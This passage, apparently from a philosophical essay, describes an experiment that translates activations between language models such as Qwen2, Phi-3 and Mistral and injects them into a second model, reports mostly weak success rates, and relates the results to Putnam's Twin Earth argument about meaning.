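In the first test, the network translated one model's activations for a question, and Cárdenas Piepereit checked whether the result was closest to the second model's activations for that question. There were 20 questions, so guessing would succeed 5% of the time. The translation succeeded 45–50% of the time for three pairs among Qwen2, Phi-3 and Mistral. From Qwen2 to FLAN-T5, which has a different design, it did no better than chance.

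He then inserted the translated activations into the second model while it answered a prompt containing only the word "Answer:". If the transfer worked, the text that followed should have resembled the original question more than the other 19. As a control, he also inserted activations from the wrong question.

| Transfer | Success with the right question's activations | Success in the control |
|---|---|---|
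| Qwen2 to Phi-3 | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2 to Mistral | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3 to Mistral | 0.0% | 3.3% |

The transfer worked for only one of the three pairs, in 7 of 30 trials, a result that was barely statistically significant. Even in most of the successful trials, the output did not answer the original question. Activations for "What is the square of 9?" led to text about the area of a triangle, and activations for a question about the number of wheels on a bicycle led to text about how many legs animals have.

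Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that he transferred a vehicle, not its meaning. He is right not to claim more, but "vehicle" is a slightly odd word for what survived, because the translation network replaced one pattern of numbers with another and the second model never received the original. The two patterns shared an effect on the subject of the text, such as arithmetic or counting parts. This effect looks more like a trace of content than a vehicle, though it is far too rough to be the content of a particular question.

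Even a more successful transfer could not settle the dispute about duplicates. In the case of the two identical models trained on Earth and Twin Earth in 1750, a researcher could move activations from one to the other without translation, and the second model would continue exactly as the first would have. Both methods of comparison would find a perfect match. Yet if Putnam is right, and if the models' words refer to anything, "water" refers to a different liquid in each model. To find that difference, the researcher would have to look at where the training text came from.
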